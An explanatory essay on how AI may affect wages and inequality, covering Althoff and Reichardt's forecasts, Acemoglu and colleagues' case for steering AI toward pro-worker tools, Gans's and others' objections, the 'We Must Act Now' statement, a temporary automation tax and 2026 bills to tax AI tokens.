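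Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use a model to make some of the most optimistic forecasts for less-skilled workers. They estimated how skills affect pay using a survey that has followed a group of Americans' careers since 1979. They then had language models rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task, and worked out how people would change occupations in response.

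In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the gap between high and low earners narrows by 24 percent. They measure the gap by dividing the wage of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers by the wage of someone who earns more than 10 percent. If those wages were $60 and $12 an hour, the ratio would be 5, and AI would reduce it to 3.8.

Nearly all the narrowing comes from what they call simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. This is close to the Turing Transformation, although a person still does the task with AI's help. In the model, automation and ordinary speed-ups raise average wages but have little effect on inequality. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, as with the inventory clerks.

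In the model, people learn by doing work that challenges them, so when AI simplifies tasks they build less skill over their careers, which reduces the overall gain. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep their value better.

The forecast also depends heavily on who uses AI, and less-skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adopting AI, which are highest for those workers, inequality still falls, by 15 percent, but the rise in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. A call center can give the tool to all its workers, while a self-employed gardener has to find it, pay for it and learn to use it.

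The forecast is weaker support for the Toronto view than it first appears, for two reasons. Althoff and Reichardt included simplification because experiments such as the call-center study had found larger gains for less-skilled workers, so their model can't independently confirm those findings. They also assume that firms compete for workers until pay equals what each worker adds to output. That assumption fixes in advance whether workers or firms keep the gain, which, as the two-task example showed, can determine whether workers come out ahead at all.

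### When AI can do most of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 percent. In response, Gans described two ways this could turn out for lawyers. The remaining work might grow to fill their day, as cheaper and better advice drew in new clients. Or there might be less work for lawyers, and fewer of them.

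The call-center and writing studies don't show which is more likely, because a person stayed in charge of the work in both. AI agents can now carry out many tasks from start to finish. If an agent answers the customer and fixes the problem alone, whether the company still has a reason to hire a novice matters more than how much the agent's suggestions would have helped one.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to succeed more often as a collaborator than as a replacement. They argue that a tool working alone has to be right almost every time, while an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because an expert can catch its mistakes. This argument weakens as the systems become more reliable. By this reasoning, experts are also better protected from replacement than beginners, who are less able to spot a bad suggestion.

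The telephone operators that Agrawal and colleagues describe at the start of their paper may be a better guide than the call-center agents to jobs in which no common task is left over. Automatic switches took over connecting calls, and an occupation that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans almost disappeared.

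## Should governments steer AI away from automation?

Acemoglu and colleagues made the fullest case for steering AI away from automation in their February 2026 paper on pro-worker AI. They accept that firms will keep automating and that customers often benefit, but they think the market supplies too few tools that make workers' expertise more valuable. They want governments to use taxes, funding, procurement or rules to steer which technologies companies develop and adopt. They don't cite "Do We Want Less Automation?", but one of their categories comes very close to the Turing Transformation.

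### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they affect workers' expertise and the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
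| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls | No |
| New task creation | Ethernet and fiber optics | Rises | Rises | Yes, unambiguously |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |

The first two types can help or hurt workers, depending on prices. If an electrician can wire twice as many rooms in a day but the price per room falls by more than half, the electrician earns less. A cable-installing robot does more lasting harm because the electrician's skill at installing cable loses its value, whatever job they take next. Fiber optics, by contrast, gave electricians new expertise to sell because buildings needed people to plan and maintain the new systems.

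Expertise-leveling technology lets less expert workers do tasks once reserved for experts. For example, a medical technician with a pulse oximeter can quickly read a patient's blood oxygen. Previously, one person drew the blood, another analyzed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The technician gains, but the others may lose unless they can move on to harder work.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe much the same winners and losers as Acemoglu and colleagues, but weigh them differently. They would accept a smaller skill premium if many more people gain, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology unambiguously pro-worker only if it "creates only winners".

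Their example of three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics shows that few technologies could pass that test. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, and makes mechanics' training worthless. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but it also helps novices compete with veterans. Only the third, which teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, clearly passes, because almost nobody does that job yet. They concede that such a tool may be rare.

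Even when technology creates new tasks, some workers can lose out. The car created work for mechanics but took it from people who shod horses. The workers who benefit may also not be the ones who lost out. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly displaced factory and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required far more education.

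One of the real cases that Acemoglu and colleagues describe is hard to distinguish from the Toronto mechanism. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that turns their typed messages into speech and customers' replies into text. These couriers had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience, and the tool closed the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues class it as pro-worker, but like the software that wrote the landscaper's email, it does a communication task that a worker finds hard, so that the worker can do the rest of the job. The main difference is that most couriers can already make a phone call, so no expert loses a skill premium.

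### Why the market might automate too much

If pro-worker tools raise productivity, firms should want to buy them. Acemoglu and colleagues say that firms mostly aren't buying them, but they call this an "informal assessment" and acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist. They offer three main explanations, some much better supported than others.

The best-supported argument for steering is that firms automate partly to weaken workers' bargaining power. Suppose a firm pays a worker $80,000 a year, and the worker could earn $60,000 elsewhere. Economists call the extra $20,000 a rent. If a machine can do the job for $70,000, buying it saves the firm $10,000 but costs the worker $20,000. The economy has spent $70,000 to free up labor worth $60,000. The paper cites a 2026 study by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, which found that firms target automation at high-rent tasks and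 that this reduces workers' earnings.

The same motive could produce a Turing Transformation. A hospital that buys diagnostic software to avoid paying doctors' salaries might give more work to nurses. Evidence that firms automate to avoid paying rents therefore supports the claim that they sometimes automate wastefully, but it doesn't rule out gains for workers who never earned those rents.

The second explanation is that AI developers are locked into existing business models. The leading companies know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups want to build products those companies will buy. This is plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite no study for it, and they acknowledge that the market might correct itself if pro-worker tools prove profitable.

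Their third explanation is ideological. They suspect that researchers and companies put less effort into tools for workers because they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. They refer readers to *Power and Progress* for the history.

They also assume AGI is distant. If it were close, a tool that depends on a human partner might soon be obsolete, and investors would be right to avoid it. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that it would be foolish to plan for only one future. Acemoglu has since become more impressed by the technology. In an interview for *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he praised frontier models' progress in coding and mathematical proof, but said they still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting".

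### What governments could do

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions. The simplest is to tax a firm equally whether it hires and trains a worker or buys equipment and software. As Acemoglu argued in 2021, US taxes favor the equipment and software. Removing that advantage would not require officials to decide which AI tools are good for workers, because firms would still make the choice.

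Procurement would require more judgment. Government insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending, so officials could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers and buy tools that meet them. There is a precedent in electronic health records, which spread from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade after a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties. That shows governments can speed up adoption of a product they have already chosen, but it's weaker evidence that they can choose well.

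Governments could give grants for research on how people and AI systems should collaborate, since some combinations perform better than either alone and others perform worse. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference. They suggest using prize competitions, rather than contracts that specify the product in advance, to keep officials from backing weak ideas.

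They would also loosen occupational licensing, the rules on who may do which work. For decades, the American Medical Association has resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, although they can handle many tasks once limited to doctors. Better tools will lead to more disputes like this between professions.

This proposal directly supports the Toronto mechanism, because nurses need legal permission to act on what diagnostic software finds. The paper also suggests that public insurance could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI, which would support the mechanism too. Acemoglu and colleagues rate expertise-leveling as ambiguous, yet they recommend these two policies that would encourage it, so the two camps want some of the same reforms, at least in health care.

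The remaining proposals are to hire more AI experts in government, enforce antitrust law, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people whose work is used to train AI.

### Gans's reply

Gans wrote in his newsletter that the paper had "very much annoyed" him. He began with its definition of pro-worker technology, which requires a technology both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. He argued that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so giving it to more people tends to make it worth less. This is a real problem for expertise-leveling tools, but less of one for new tasks, where demand for a skill can grow before many people have it.

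His best example is education, which also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass schooling took away their advantage. Nobody concludes that schooling was bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that they call expertise-leveling ambiguous, not bad, and that a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker in their sense. But then universal literacy would not count as pro-worker, which makes the label a poor guide to what governments should promote.

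Teaching a skill and automating it may open the same job, but the analogy misses that only teaching gives the worker bargaining power, because a person who learns to read can take the skill to any employer. Someone who relies on software to write can lose the ability when the subscription ends or the price rises.

Gans also argued that economists can't reliably predict whether a technology will help workers. He pointed to the AI aid for teachers that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, which might make teachers' work more sophisticated or might let more people teach. Their paper contains a stronger example, a comparison between an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and the app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They call the assistant potentially pro-worker and reject that label for the app, though they guess that the technology is much the same. They write that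 the difference is "intention rather than technology". They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too, so a government that subsidized it to help workers could end up funding surveillance of them.

Finally, Gans wanted the policies to follow from a demonstrated market failure, as a carbon tax follows from the unpriced cost of pollution. He dismissed the nine proposals as a "laundry list", which is only partly fair. Equal taxation targets a specific distortion, though one caused by government, and antitrust enforcement addresses the claim about developers' business models. But none of the proposals is designed specifically for the failure with the best evidence, automation to capture rents, though giving workers a voice comes closest.

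Gans's earlier review of *Power and Progress* was friendlier. He called the book terrific, and he and the economist Andrew Leigh had argued similarly in 2019 about choosing the direction of technology. But he used one of the book's examples against its claim that firms are short-sighted about workers. AI experts had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but demand for radiologists had grown. He did expect customer-service employment to fall fairly rapidly, but by August 2026 it had barely changed, according to Acemoglu's interview with Lichtenberg. Economists on both sides have found these effects hard to predict.

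### The "We Must Act Now" statement

In July 2026 a much wider group joined the argument over steering. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number of signatories at almost 2,000. They included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the co-directors of the center, where Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson work, also signed.

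The statement is three short paragraphs long. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They call for research and for institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". They prescribe no policies, as Poets&Quants noted in *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn We Must Act Now* (2026).

Agrawal helped organize it, together with Brynjolfsson, the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Tom Cunningham. The wording is compatible with both Brynjolfsson's position and that of "Do We Want Less Automation?", so Agrawal's involvement need not mean that he had changed sides. In the comments that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published, Brynjolfsson wanted AI to complement people "rather than simply imitate them", a distinction that the Toronto economists had disputed. Software that diagnoses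 patients, for example, imitates doctors and complements nurses. Agrawal wrote instead about redesigning political and economic systems.

Acemoglu had more influence on the text than most signatories. In remarks quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith, he said he could not have signed the first version and had helped revise it. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, objected that signing would associate him with whatever policies the organizers proposed later. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, an essay in the newsletter geekway, proposes an alternative text that drops steering and instead asks for the ability to respond quickly once problems appear.

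### Could anyone steer well?

Smith also thinks steering is close to impossible. Inventors rarely know how businesses will use an invention, and the more general the technology, the less they know. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power, so he had no way to tell whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith thinks a panel of experts that rewarded some kinds of AI and discouraged others would be acting almost at random. He added that employment rates for Americans in their early twenties and for those aged 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT.

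The Economic Innovation Group makes a similar case in more detail in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. To identify "so-so" automation in advance, officials would have to predict whether a tool will replace or assist people, how much more firms will produce with it, and what later inventions it will make possible. The think tank also warns that the largest AI companies know more than their regulators and could shape the rules to keep out competitors.

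Its main historical example is telephone operators. Research by economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches were less likely to be working years later, and those who did find work often earned less. But young women who entered the labor market afterward found other jobs without a large fall in wages. The switches also led to modern telecommunications. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help existing workers through such changes and leave the technology alone.

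These objections apply most strongly to procurement and research grants, because officials would have to judge a tool's likely effect on workers. They barely apply to equal taxation or looser licensing. And if AI's effects are unpredictable, nobody can be confident that the market has found the best direction. Smith concedes this, but thinks a large intervention would be more likely to make things worse.

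*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, a blunter attack from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that displacement is usually temporary and that many of the jobs at risk are tedious or painful. In the latest US government survey it cites, about 66 percent of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years were working again, and most of those in new full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. About a third were still without work, and the pay comparison excludes them. ITIF also overstates its opponents' view by calling the three economists Luddites, though they wrote that automation "is not immoral or intrinsically undesirable".

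### A temporary tax on automation

Critics of steering mostly agree that governments should help displaced workers adjust. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show why slowing automation might be part of that help, even if the government doesn't care about inequality and can't tell good technologies from bad ones.

The argument depends on workers' limited access to credit. Suppose a machine operator who earns $40,000 loses the job, makes $20,000 a year for two years, and then finds work at $35,000. With savings or a loan, the operator could spread the loss over many years. Without either, the operator has to halve spending immediately. Money is worth far more to the operator during those two years than later, but firms consider only their own profits when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly. A tax that delays some automation keeps up displaced workers'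 income when they need it most.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data on occupations and wages since 1980. In the model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. Society as a whole gains 0.20 percent.

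That benefit is small, and much smaller than the economists first estimated. An earlier version of the study put the gain at 4 percent, twenty times as much, and called for about 40 years of taxation (Olson, 2022, *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits*). The published version still finds the tax useful, because helping displaced workers as much through wage supplements would cost the government about $20,000 for the average worker.

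The case for the tax is also temporary, because there is no reason to slow firms down once workers have moved to new occupations. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), which considers only the long run, finds that the best robot tax in its main scenario is zero.

Beraja doubted that the argument would carry over from robots to generative AI. In Beraja (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, a set of slides for a course for economists, he noted that robots replaced routine workers on low and middle wages, while AI was likely to automate the work of lawyers, journalists and software developers, who are less likely to run out of money. He mentioned call centers and college debt as possible exceptions. The Toronto economists also assume that AI copies well-paid skills. If they are right, the credit argument for slowing AI down is weaker as well, though it keeps more of its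 force if AI mostly displaces call-center agents.

### Bills to tax AI

Proposals in Congress have focused more on raising money than on choosing between kinds of AI. In June 2026 some progressives suggested taxing data centers' energy and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren was a leading supporter of taxing the industry.

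Two bills to tax AI and support workers followed in 2026. Rep. Greg Casar announced the first on August 7, with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs as fellow sponsors (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens and, if AI caused mass unemployment, fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). All four sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when they introduced the bills.

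*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options, including robot taxes on employers, windfall taxes on AI companies' profits and equal tax treatment of labor and capital, but does not recommend any one of them.

A token tax would fall on the landscaper's email as well as on software that replaces a call center. In the two-task example, suppose the tax adds 0.05 to the 0.25 cost of each unit of AI work. An AI-assisted worker makes 1.2 units, so the tax reduces what is left for the worker and the firm from 0.9 to 0.84. A firm that automated both tasks would pay the tax twice on every unit, which gives it slightly more reason to keep a person. Cutting taxes on wages would also encourage the firm to keep people, without making a nurse's diagnostic software more expensive.
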